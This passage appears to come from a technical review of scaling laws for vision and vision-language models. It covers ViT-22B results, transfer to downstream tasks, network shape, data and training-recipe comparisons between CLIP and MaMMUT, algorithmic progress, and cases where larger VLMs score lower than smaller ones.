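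The table compares it with ViT-e. The last column is the change in error as a share of its earlier value.

| Test | ViT-e (3.9 billion) | ViT-22B (21.7 billion) | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 90.70% | 90.62% | +1% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 89.26% | 89.51% | −2% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 85.4% | 85.9% | −3% |
| ObjectNet, linear probe | 71.54% | 74.30% | −10% |
| ObjectNet, after fine-tuning on ImageNet | 72.53% | 76.70% | −15% |
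| ObjectNet, zero-shot | 84.9% | 87.6% | −18% |
| Kinetics 400 (actions in video) | 86.5% | 88.0% | −11% |

For the zero-shot rows, the team froze each encoder and trained a text encoder to match it. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

Increasing model size appears to have stopped improving accuracy on ImageNet, where the fine-tuned error of 9.4% is close to the 9% floor in Zhai's formula. A flat score like this can mean that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. The larger model still scored higher on ObjectNet, with the largest gains in the fine-tuned and zero-shot tests, which shows that it had learned something useful.

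Other measures improved too. When Djolonga and colleagues trained the same decoder to estimate distances from a single street photograph, the average relative error was 0.112 with ViT-e and 0.095 with ViT-22B. They note that both encoders learned from the same data, which makes this a fairly good test of the effect of size. For a given error rate, ViT-22B's confidence also matched its accuracy better than that of earlier models. When an object's shape and texture pointed to different categories, one version of ViT-22B chose the category that matched the shape 87% of the time, compared with 20–30% for most vision models and 96% for people.

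The gains weren't universal. At dividing images into labelled regions, ViT-22B beat the 1.8-billion-parameter ViT-G by 2.3 points with 1,200 training images each, but the two scored about the same when trained on the full set. On a dataset of faces, size alone did not change how unevenly predictions were distributed between men and women, although accuracy for the two groups became more equal. CoCa, which was trained on images and text and has a far smaller image encoder, reached 86.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, higher than ViT-22B.

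A model that follows shape more often may still not process images as people do. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares the internal activity of vision models with recordings from brains. The similarity rises with parameters, data and compute and then levels off, earliest for parameters. The curves also described models outside the set used to fit them, which is unusual. But a shared plateau is probably easier to predict across families than a slope, because on a plateau the forecast for a large model hardly depends on its exact size.

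### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet and a few similar tests. Laboratories pay for large encoders partly because they expect a better pretrained model to be better at everything else. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) supported that expectation by finding that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on other datasets. Part of the advantage came from the network designs themselves. Even when each design was trained from scratch on the new tasks, its accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.55 with its ImageNet accuracy, and 0.86 for the larger datasets.

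The main challenge to this view came from *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), which examined more than 4,800 experiments, most of them run by other researchers for their own purposes. The experiments covered 2,974 ViTs, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (networks that mix information between patches without attention) and 249 convolutional ResNets, with roughly 10 million to 10 billion parameters. The models were pretrained on either 303 million JFT images or 14 million ImageNet-21k images. The paper compared each model's accuracy on the pretraining task with its accuracy on up to 25 later tasks, mostly with a frozen encoder and 1 to 25 labelled examples per category.

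If both errors followed pure power laws, a plot of one against the other would be a straight line on log-log axes. The actual plots bent, and Abnar and colleagues fitted them with

e_later = k · (e_pre)^α + e_IR

where e_pre is the error on the pretraining task, e_later is the error on the later task, and k and α are fitted constants (this α is not an exponent for N). The last term, e_IR, is the error that would remain on the later task even if the pretraining error fell to zero. For most tasks it was well above zero.

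They fitted this formula to the upper edge of the cloud of points, which represents the best accuracy on the later task for each pretraining accuracy. Any point on a straight edge between two models can be reached by using the first model for a random share of the images and the second for the rest. The edge also doesn't move if researchers train many mediocre models of one kind.

The team tested the formula by fitting it to models with a pretraining accuracy below 45% and using it to predict the later-task accuracy of models between 45% and 50%. The predictions were close, but e_IR describes a model with 100% pretraining accuracy, about twice the highest in that test, so its exact values are uncertain. The flattening is better established, because accuracy on several tasks had stopped improving within the measured range. Two of the clearest examples were recognising types of tissue in colorectal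 cancer slides and types of land use in aerial photographs.

The team also ran controlled experiments with four ViT sizes, from about 9 million to 324 million parameters, and varied the share of JFT and the length of training. For each downstream task, all three changes moved the models along the same curve relating pretraining accuracy to downstream accuracy. Increasing the parameter count had the largest effect, but it helped on the downstream task only as far as it raised pretraining accuracy. Knowing a model's parameter count as well as its pretraining accuracy barely improved predictions of its downstream accuracy.

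The proposed explanation is that early layers respond to simple features that many tasks share, while late layers respond to finer distinctions that are useful for the pretraining categories. The last layers gave the best results on ImageNet, which resembles the pretraining dataset, JFT. On tissue slides, a classifier attached to layer 5 or 6 did better than one attached to the end of the network, so improving the late layers does little for such a task.

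Pretraining accuracy and accuracy on later tasks can move in opposite directions. Zhai and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large weights in the final layer lowered pretraining accuracy but raised few-shot accuracy. Abnar and colleagues confirmed this and found that the best penalty strength differed from task to task, so no single pretrained model was best for all tasks. The ranking of training methods can also change between ImageNet and other datasets. In *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (2021), ordinary supervised training reached 75.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 67.7% for the self-supervised method MoCo-v2, but MoCo-v2 led 69.7% to 65.2% on nine datasets of fine-grained categories.

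### How far the objection reaches

This objection does not apply to Zhai's formulas, which the group fitted directly to ImageNet error rather than to pretraining accuracy. It does weaken the broader claim that a smooth curve on ImageNet predicts a similar gain on tissue slides or aerial photographs.

Part of each floor in Abnar's fits also comes from the few-shot test or the choice of training images, as with the 12% and 24% floors on ImageNet, so the floors are not simply limits on what larger models can do. They usually fell when the classifier had more labelled examples, and they changed with the pretraining dataset. Abnar and colleagues use this to argue that the floors can't come only from ambiguous labels in the later tasks. They recommend investing in more diverse data as well as in scale.

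Djolonga and colleagues repeated the few-shot tests on the same 25 tasks with ViT-22B and found that accuracy improved with size on many tasks but not all. They suggest that the model's long output vectors, with 6,144 numbers each, let a small classifier overfit, and that stronger regularisation might help, but they left this for later work. Vector length can't be the whole explanation, because Abnar's curves flattened for ViTs with much shorter vectors.

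A practical answer is to fit the scaling curve directly to scores on downstream tasks. *TESSERA v2* (2026) does this for self-supervised encoders of satellite data. Across 395 training runs, pretraining loss was nearly useless as a guide to the combined downstream score, with a correlation of only −0.18. But a law fitted to the downstream scores of encoders with up to 278 million parameters extrapolated to encoders with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters.

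The same approach works for models trained on captions. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits zero-shot ImageNet error against compute for CLIP and for MaMMUT, which learns both to match captions to images and to write them. The researchers checked the fits by using only the runs with less compute to predict the results of those with more. The fitted constants differed between the two designs, and MaMMUT improved faster with compute.

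## The view that data, training method and network shape matter more than size

Supporters of this view accept that performance follows smooth curves as models grow, but they argue that each curve applies to only one combination of network shape, training data and training method. Changing that combination can produce a larger gain than doubling the parameter count.

### Width, depth and MLP size

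Two ViTs with the same number of parameters can have different shapes. The width of a ViT is the length of the vector that represents each patch, and the depth is the number of layers. Shape also includes the size of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network in each layer that processes each patch's vector separately. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly affects the loss of language models. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) tested how much shape matters for images in *Getting ViT in Shape*.

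They fitted a separate formula for width, depth and MLP size, using ten-shot ImageNet error:

error = α · x^−a + (β · x^b + ξ) · t^−c + ε

Here x is the dimension in question, t is training compute, ε is the floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows. The middle term is the error due to limited training, which falls with compute but rises with x. Balancing the two terms, as with Chinchilla's formula, gives

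best x ∝ t^s, with s = c / (a + b)

To find the exponents s, the team started from a very large network, with a width of 1,968, 40 layers and an MLP size of 6,144. They shrank one dimension at a time, so that the other two never limited performance. They then used a set of small models, which needed little compute, to find a good starting shape to scale up. All this took 115 training runs.

The exponents were about 0.6 for MLP size, 0.45 for depth and 0.22 for width. The team divides each increase in compute equally among the three dimensions, so ten times the compute makes the MLP about 1.6 times larger and the network 1.4 times deeper and 1.2 times wider. The parameter count grows about 2.5-fold, whereas Henighan's rule for image generators would increase it fivefold.

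Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used these exponents to design SoViT-400m/14, a 27-layer network with 428 million parameters. They designed it for the same amount of training compute that Zhai and colleagues had used for the billion-parameter ViT-g/14. Because SoViT is smaller, it could train on 40 billion images with that compute instead of 16 billion, counting repeats.

| Test | ViT-L/16 (303 million) | SoViT-400m/14 (428 million) | ViT-g/14 (1.0 billion) |
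|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten-shot | 81.5% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 86.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| ObjectNet, linear probe | 63.5% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| Questions about text in images (OCR-VQA) | 48.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Questions about objects and their relations (GQA) | 55.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Dividing a scene into labelled objects and regions (quality score) | 43.5 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

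After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SoViT reached 90.3%, against 90.2% for ViT-g/14 and 90.4% for ViT-G/14, which has more than four times as many parameters.

The rough trend in N from the previous section, with its 12% floor and exponent of 0.44, predicts a ten-shot error of about 17.6% for a model with 428 million parameters. SoViT, at that size, had an error of 15.9%, which the trend predicts for a model with nearly 1 billion. Some of that gain comes from the longer training, and SoViT also uses smaller patches than the ViT-L/16 in that trend.

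A smaller experiment separates the effect of shape from that of size. Given the same compute as a ViT-B/14 trained on 4 billion images, a network of about 150 million parameters with the optimised shape reached 78.5% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for the ViT-B/14. Enlarging ViT-B/14 to 150 million parameters while keeping its original proportions also improved accuracy, but by less than the optimised shape did. Making the optimised network wider or narrower at the same compute noticeably lowered its accuracy.

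The best shape depends on the task, at least for small models, where the best one for classification was not the best for captioning. SoViT also did clearly worse than the billion-parameter ViT-g/14 at segmentation and on GQA, so the larger model had learned something the ImageNet tests don't measure.

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) tracks how patch vectors change from layer to layer. In the models it covers, extra layers mostly lengthen phases of processing that shallower networks already have, which is one reason to avoid growing a ViT by depth alone. This fits the results on shape, but it comes from observing a few trained networks, not from testing different shapes.

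### Convolutional networks at equal compute

Before ViTs, most image models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image so that each filter can detect its pattern anywhere. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that ViTs need a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets. Many researchers concluded that ViTs benefit more from scale than convolutional networks do.

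Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argued that the ResNet was a weak baseline. They trained a stronger convolutional family, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images from Google's JFT collection, using 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. They kept the 2021 design and training procedure, apart from tuning settings such as the learning rate. The loss on held-out images followed a straight line against compute on log-log axes, and the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as ViTs trained with similar compute.

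| Model | Pretraining, TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 (estimate) | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 (estimate) | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 (estimate) | 90.45% |

Changing the fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The best NFNet result without extra training images was 86.8%, so the large dataset improved accuracy far more than the choice among these four networks did.

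The comparison has two weaknesses. Smith and colleagues note that NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 chips and run less well on others. The scores are also all close to the 9% error floor that Zhai and colleagues fitted for fine-tuned ImageNet, and near that floor even quite different models would score alike. But smaller models provide similar evidence. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that redesigned convolutional networks match or beat Swin Transformers of similar size when both are trained on ImageNet-22K. *CoAtNet* (2021) combines convolution with attention and reaches 88.56% on ImageNet, about the same as the 88.55% of ViT-H/14, which is 2.3 times larger and trained on a dataset 23 times larger.

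Smith and colleagues argue that their result supports the "bitter lesson", a maxim in AI research that computing power beats clever design in the long run. They write that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. This weakens the claim that network design is decisive, but it doesn't show that parameter count predicts accuracy. SoViT and ViT-G/14 differ more than fourfold in parameter count but by about 0.1 points in accuracy.

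### The same networks trained on different data

The clearest evidence about data comes from networks with the same design trained on different data. Cherti and colleagues trained OpenCLIP models on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and compared them with the B/32, B/16 and L/14 models that OpenAI had trained on 400 million private pairs. The training recipes were nearly the same. The main difference was that OpenCLIP used larger batches, and control runs suggested that batch size changes accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

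They took the lowest error at each level of compute and fitted a pure power law, error = β · C^−α, for each task and data source. In the table's two retrieval tests, the model must rank the right image in its top five for a caption. The percentages, calculated from the exponents, show how much of the error is removed by using ten times the compute.

| Task | α, LAION | α, OpenAI's data | Error removed, LAION | Error removed, OpenAI's data |
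|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Five harder variants of ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 | 35% | 21% |

Models trained on OpenAI's data improved faster on classification, and those trained on LAION improved faster on retrieval. With an L/14 network, the OpenAI and LAION models had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.5% and 75.2%), but they scored 61.1% and 71.1% on MS-COCO retrieval. Doubling the size of the LAION model's image encoder, to H/14, raised its retrieval score only to 73.4%. The LAION models trained on 34 billion samples and OpenAI's on 13 billion, which probably explains some of the ten-point retrieval gap. It also means that LAION models needed much more training to match OpenAI's on ImageNet.

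Cherti and colleagues suggest that the cause is how each dataset was selected. OpenAI's selection procedure may have favoured the kinds of object in ImageNet. LAION's makers kept image-text pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored as a good match, and retrieval tests how well a model matches images to text. This explanation is plausible but untested, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its data. OpenAI's curve is also based mainly on three models, although some convolutional CLIP models follow the same pattern.

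Labels can have an even larger effect. Cherti and colleagues predicted from their curve that a ViT-G/14 trained on 68 billion LAION samples would reach 81.9% on ImageNet. Three earlier models, BASIC, LiT and CoCa, had already reached 85% to 86% using Google's JFT images, whose labels correspond to 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These models also had larger encoders, more private data and several stages of training, so the labels don't explain the whole difference.

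On other tasks, models trained on LAION improve little with scale. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that more compute barely improves the understanding of negation across 32 OpenCLIP models, and links such failures to what people leave out when they write captions.

### Two training methods whose curves cross

Cherti and colleagues used only three training lengths, and just one for each of their two largest encoders, so they had few points to fit a curve to. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much denser set of measurements. It compares CLIP with MaMMUT, whose text network runs twice on each caption, once to match it with an image and once to learn to write it.

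The team used five image encoders, from S to H, each with three patch sizes, for 15 configurations. They combined these with 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples, and tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for each run. The main dataset, DataComp-1.4B, has 1.4 billion pairs, so even the longest runs repeated each pair fewer than three times.

For each level of compute they kept the lowest error and fitted

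error = A · (C + B)^−α + E

C is compute in GFLOPs, or billions of operations, counted as the operations for one forward pass times the number of samples. B and E play the same roles as the small added number and the floor in Zhai's formulas. For zero-shot ImageNet the published constants are

| | A | B | α | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.9 | about 1.0 × 10^8 | 0.227 | 0.111 |
| MaMMUT | 80.0 | about 2.0 × 10^8 | 0.233 | 0.076 |

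The values of B here are calculated by taking the published figures, 18.4 and 19.1, as natural logarithms. The formula then reproduces the team's predictions and gives the following errors.

| Compute, GFLOPs | CLIP | MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 62% | 69% |
| 10^10 | 42% | 45% |
| 10^11 | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 10^12 | 22.0% | 20.4% |

CLIP performs better at low compute, but MaMMUT overtakes it at around 10^11 GFLOPs, roughly the compute needed to train a B/16 CLIP model on 2.5 billion image-text pairs. Nezhurina and colleagues estimated that the crossover falls between 10^10 and 10^11 GFLOPs on all three datasets they tried, for both ImageNet classification and MS-COCO retrieval. When they fine-tuned the models for segmentation, MaMMUT was ahead from about 10^9 GFLOPs.

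A laboratory that tested both methods at 10^9 GFLOPs would therefore see CLIP ahead by about seven points, choose it, and end up with the worse model at 10^12. A single large test would find the better method for that budget, but it wouldn't show that the other method is better at smaller budgets. This is a reason for caution about the results of *CLIMP* (2026), which replaces the transformers in CLIP with Mamba, a type of network that updates an internal state as it reads a sequence. CLIMP beats transformer versions with 1, 3 and 12 million training pairs. A steady lead over that range is encouraging, but those datasets are at least a hundred times smaller than DataComp-1.4B.

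### Why exponents alone don't rank recipes

A comparison of two recipes should consider their floors as well as their exponents. CLIP and MaMMUT have almost equal exponents, 0.227 and 0.233, and most of MaMMUT's advantage at high compute comes from its lower floor.

Nezhurina and colleagues also fitted models trained with a constant learning rate instead of one that falls towards zero. CLIP's exponent was then 0.168 with a floor of 12.1%, and MaMMUT's was 0.379 with a floor of 19.8%. MaMMUT's exponent is more than twice CLIP's, but its curve flattens at a higher error, so extending both formulas puts CLIP back in the lead near 10^13 GFLOPs. That second crossing lies beyond the measurements and may never happen. MaMMUT's floor more than doubled between the two learning-rate schedules, which suggests that the floor partly reflects how the models were trained and fitted.

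To avoid the problem, the team compared the slopes of the fitted curves at particular amounts of compute. Slopes depend less on the floor because they describe the curve within the range of the data. At 10^11 GFLOPs, where the two models' errors are about equal, MaMMUT's error was falling about 17% faster than CLIP's.

Exponents from different studies are even harder to compare. CLIP has an exponent of 0.11 in Cherti's fit and 0.227 in Nezhurina's. The two studies used different datasets, and Cherti and colleagues also fitted a formula without a floor, which makes any exponent smaller.

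### Testing the forecasts

The forecasts from runs that used less compute were close for CLIP. For an H/14 model trained on 3 billion samples, Nezhurina and colleagues predicted 77.9% and measured 78.4%. They also predicted 79.6% for an L/14 model trained on 12.8 billion samples, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An existing DataComp model of this kind scored 79.2%.

The forecast for MaMMUT was less accurate. An L/14 model trained on 12.8 billion samples was predicted to score 82.0% (interval 81.5% to 82.6%), but it scored 80.3%. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data, since 12.8 billion samples is about nine passes through DataComp-1.4B and the curve assumes mostly fresh data. But the CLIP model also repeated its data about nine times and fell only 0.4 points short of its forecast. Either repetition harms MaMMUT more, or its curve was too optimistic.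 MaMMUT still beat CLIP, but by 1.1 points instead of the predicted 2.4, and it used about a fifth more compute.

### Comparing datasets and other training methods

The same procedure can compare datasets. DataComp-1.4B gave better ImageNet accuracy than Re-LAION-1.4B, a cleaned version of LAION, for both CLIP and MaMMUT. Re-LAION was only slightly ahead on MS-COCO retrieval. The team also confirmed Cherti's finding that OpenAI's data is better for classification and LAION is better for retrieval.

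A third dataset, DFN-1.4B, beat the other two on both tasks, but the team tested it only up to about 10^11 GFLOPs. Its creators also chose the pairs with a filtering model fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the two benchmarks used in the comparison. That could make the data look better than it would on unrelated tasks.

Published L/14 models show how large these effects can be. Their zero-shot ImageNet accuracy ranges from 75.2% for the one trained on LAION-2B to 81.4% for one trained on DFN data, with an EVA-CLIP model at 79.8%. This 6.2-point range is more than twice what Cherti and colleagues gained by doubling the size of the image encoder.

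A supposed advantage in training method can disappear when models are trained on the same data. SigLIP is a version of CLIP that judges each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. Google's SigLIP models score well, and many developers prefer them as vision encoders. But when Nezhurina and colleagues trained both methods on DataComp-1.4B, SigLIP improved with compute no faster than CLIP, and possibly more slowly. Google's private training data may therefore explain much of SigLIP's reputation. MaMMUT also beat CoCa, which combines the same two training tasks in a different network, while a model trained only to write captions did worse than CLIP.

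### How much progress came from better methods

These experiments compare recipes at one point in time. Other researchers have asked how much of the improvement in image recognition over the years came from better methods and how much from scale.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. At the rate of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

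That figure depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that old methods can reach an easy target with more compute, but might never reach a hard one. They estimate that the compute required halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and every three weeks for 88%.

Their alternative was to fit one formula to published ImageNet results from many different models:

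accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) keeps each factor between 0 and 1. Effective compute and effective data are on logarithmic scales, and each also rises by a fixed amount per year to represent better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu replace model size in Chinchilla's formula with training compute because compute fit the results better.

To divide up the progress between two models, they change the year, the compute and the amount of data one at a time and record how much predicted accuracy rises at each step. The rise credited to each factor depends on the order of the changes, so they average it over all six orders, which gives the factor's Shapley value.

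| Progress from | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Overall, methods mattered about as much as compute, more in the early years and less later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. The data was so limited that several quite different sets of constants fitted almost equally well. The formula also includes the number of training images but not their quality, so gains from better captions or cleaner labels would count as gains from methods.

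Some methods only help at large scale, so any division of credit between method and scale is partly arbitrary. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy updated a digit-reading network from 1989 with modern techniques and more than halved its error without extra data or compute. But when he replaced it with a miniature ViT that used the same compute, the ViT did badly. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly concludes that measured gains from better methods depend on the amount of compute and on the older method chosen for comparison. Developers with the largest budgets gained far more than those with small ones.

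### The reply from smooth scaling

Those who emphasise smooth scaling can accept nearly all of this evidence. NFNets, OpenCLIP and MaMMUT each follow their own scaling law, and more compute improved all three on the main benchmarks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found SoViT's shape by fitting scaling laws, and Nezhurina and colleagues needed such laws to discover that MaMMUT overtakes CLIP. On this view, a better recipe changes the law's constants, but scale still determines how far along the curve a model gets.

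The reply is convincing for models that share a recipe, as the forecasts for larger CLIP models show. It does not help much with a new family whose constants nobody has measured. Measuring them takes a lot of compute, and Nezhurina and colleagues used about 2.3 million GPU-hours for their curves.

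## The view that size stops helping on some visual tasks

Researchers who emphasize smooth scaling and those who emphasize the training recipe agree that larger models do better, given enough data and a sound recipe. Others dispute this for particular visual tasks. Accuracy levels off on some tests as models grow, and on others a larger model scores lower than a smaller one from the same family, which researchers call inverse scaling.

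Scaling up vision-language models (VLMs) may stop helping on some visual tasks because developers add most of the extra parameters to the language backbone, while the vision encoder often stays about the same size. For example, the Qwen3-VL models with 8 billion and 235 billion total parameters both use an encoder of about 0.4 billion. A larger backbone can't recover a detail that the encoder fails to pass on.

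Developers' own figures also show larger models sometimes scoring lower than smaller ones. Saxena and colleagues, whose comparison of 19 VLMs is the main evidence for this view, cite the Qwen3-VL technical report, in which accuracy on a counting test falls from 88.4% at 2 billion parameters to 84.9% at 4 billion and 80.5% at 8 billion. Saxena and colleagues' own measurements of the same family show how much the benefit of size depends on the benchmark. In a model name like 30B-A3B, the first number is the total parameter count and the second is the number active for each token.

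| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU test (university subjects) | 41.6% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 64.2% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 57.2% | 70.9% | 73.6% | 74.5% | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 54.7% | 66.4% | 65.9% | 62.4% | 66.7% | 68.8% |

Between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 15.5 points on MMMU and 10.6 on MathVista, but by only 2.4 on BLINK.

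### Counting the questions that only one model gets right

Saxena and colleagues tested six models from Qwen3-VL, eight from InternVL3.5, three from Gemma 3 and two from Molmo 2. The models range from about 1 billion to 241 billion total parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight established benchmarks, without step-by-step reasoning. The benchmarks sort their questions into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or object localization.

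For each subtask and each pair of models in a family, the team counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted the number that only the larger one got right. They classified a comparison as inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and this difference was at least five.

The 10,434 comparisons included 375 cases, or 3.6%. The rate was 14.4% on BLINK and under 2% on MathVista and on AI2D, a test of reading diagrams. Every model family and every benchmark had at least one case.

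Thirteen subtasks had cases in three or more families. A mistake in one laboratory's training recipe wouldn't explain a reversal that other laboratories' models share. If each family's cases had been spread randomly across subtasks, about four subtasks would have recurred this often. That estimate, calculated from the published lists of cases, is somewhat too low because subtasks with many questions reach the five-question threshold more easily, but the overlap probably isn't all coincidence.

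### The Jigsaw subtask

BLINK's Jigsaw, one of the recurring subtasks, has 150 questions. Each shows a picture with a corner missing and two candidate pieces, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84% and Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B scored 60%. The 4B model alone was right on 45 questions, and the 30B-A3B model alone on 9. If the two models were equally good, the 4B model would win at least 45 of these 54 questions about once in 2.7 million tries.

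The 4B model's win over the 30B-A3B model is inverse scaling only if size means total parameters. The 30B-A3B model is a mixture of experts with only 3 billion active parameters, so it does less computation per token than the 4B model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, avoid this ambiguity. The dense Qwen3-VL 32B scored 62% on Jigsaw, 22 points below a model an eighth of its size. In the Molmo 2 family, where both models are dense, the 4B model scored 79% and the 8B model 59%.

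Part of the Qwen gap comes from how the models respond to option order. In a later run, the 4B model led the 32B model by a net 30 questions. When the team swapped the two options, the lead fell to 9, mostly because the 32B model improved from 61% to 70%. The same swap widened the gap between the Molmo models.

Some of the other large gaps probably don't reflect worse perception. BLINK's Multi-view Reasoning subtask, which had cases in all four families, asks whether a camera moved left or right between two frames. In the later run, Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B both scored 52%, about what guessing would give, and the 32B model scored 24%. Reversing all of the 32B model's answers would have given 76%, so it probably detects the movement better than the smaller models do but confuses the camera's direction with that of the objects in view.

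### How much could be chance

A lead of five questions is easy to get by luck. If two equally good models disagree on 25 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five about 21% of the time. The count of 375 is therefore not enough by itself to show that any reversal is real.

Saxena and colleagues tested each case for significance by calculating how often equally good models would produce a split that lopsided. The probability was below 5% in 133 of the 375 cases. They call these tests exploratory because they had selected the cases for their lopsided results and many of the comparisons overlap.

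They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. This left 54 reversals when they corrected for the 375 cases alone, and 16 when they corrected for all 10,434 comparisons. The stricter figure is fairer because the team had searched all the comparisons to find the cases. When they ran the same test in the other direction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons, about 155 times as many as the 16 reversals.

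The count of sixteen may miss some real reversals, because small subtasks rarely have enough questions to pass such a strict test. But one of the most dramatic examples shows why a strict test is needed. On 29 MMMU questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5 38B scored 62% and the 241B model scored 28%. The smaller model correctly answered ten questions that the larger one missed, and the larger model answered none that the smaller one missed. A gap like this would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. Yet on the 364 questions about the same subject in MMMU's test set, no InternVL model leads a larger one by even five questions.

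The next table shows how the rate changes with which models are paired. Each pair has 222 eligible subtasks, which gives the number of comparisons for dense models.

| Pairs compared | Comparisons | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% |
| Dense models only | 5,550 | 193 | 3.5% |
| Larger model has at least twice the active parameters | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% |
| Smallest against largest in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 | 666 | 9 | 1.4% |

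Excluding mixture-of-experts models hardly changes the rate of reversals, so they are not the main explanation. Among dense models alone, eight subtasks, including Jigsaw and Multi-view Reasoning, still show reversals in at least three families. But reversals become rarer as the difference in size grows, and InternVL3.5 1B never beats the 241B model by five questions on any subtask. In 87% of the 171 combinations of family and subtask with at least one reversal, accuracy rises and falls with size instead of falling steadily. The data fit an uneven upward trend better than a general advantage for small models.

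### What else changes with size

In 271 of the 375 cases, the two models use vision encoders of the same design and size, so these cases mostly concern the language backbone. All three Gemma 3 models share the same frozen encoder, yet the 4B model beat the 27B model by 39 points on 71 ScienceQA questions about basic economics. A fixed encoder can explain why a larger backbone doesn't help, but not why it does so much worse.

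Letting the models reason step by step removed many of the reversals. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, and in 101 cases the larger model moved at least five questions ahead. Some of this shrinkage would happen in any new test, because the team had picked the cases for their extreme results. The smaller models' scores also fell by an average of 3.9 points, while the larger models' scores rose by 5.2. About 42% of the reversals on BLINK persisted, compared with 8% of those on MMMU's test set. Reasoning may help less when the hard part is extracting information from the image, though the team did not test this explanation.

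Saxena and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong answers, or may have been trained on data with different biases, but they tested neither idea. Larger models' training data may also have included more of the benchmark questions, which would hide some reversals. The researchers leave to future work a controlled experiment in which VLMs of several sizes are trained with the same recipe. Their results, like the reversals on individual datasets in the EVA-CLIP family of image encoders, describe the models that laboratories have released.

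### Tasks for six-year-olds

Size may also fail to improve the most basic visual skills. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs on ten tasks that need little knowledge, such as following a tangled line, reading a clock and finding hidden shapes. Each task has 50 multiple-choice questions. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.3.

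| Family | Scores in order of total size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4B), 38.6 (8B), 36.3 (30B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4B), 30.3 (8B), 34.1 (14B), 33.8 (38B) |
| LLaVA-Next | 23.8 (8B), 30.1 (72B), 29.8 (110B) |

Wang and colleagues call this pattern a "Scaling Law Paradox". They propose that it comes from semantic interference, in which a more powerful language model over-reasons about a simple picture and gives a plausible answer that doesn't match the image. They describe errors that fit this idea, such as models answering that a five-legged cat has four legs. But they don't show that larger models make more of these errors, or that weakening the language model's influence would help.

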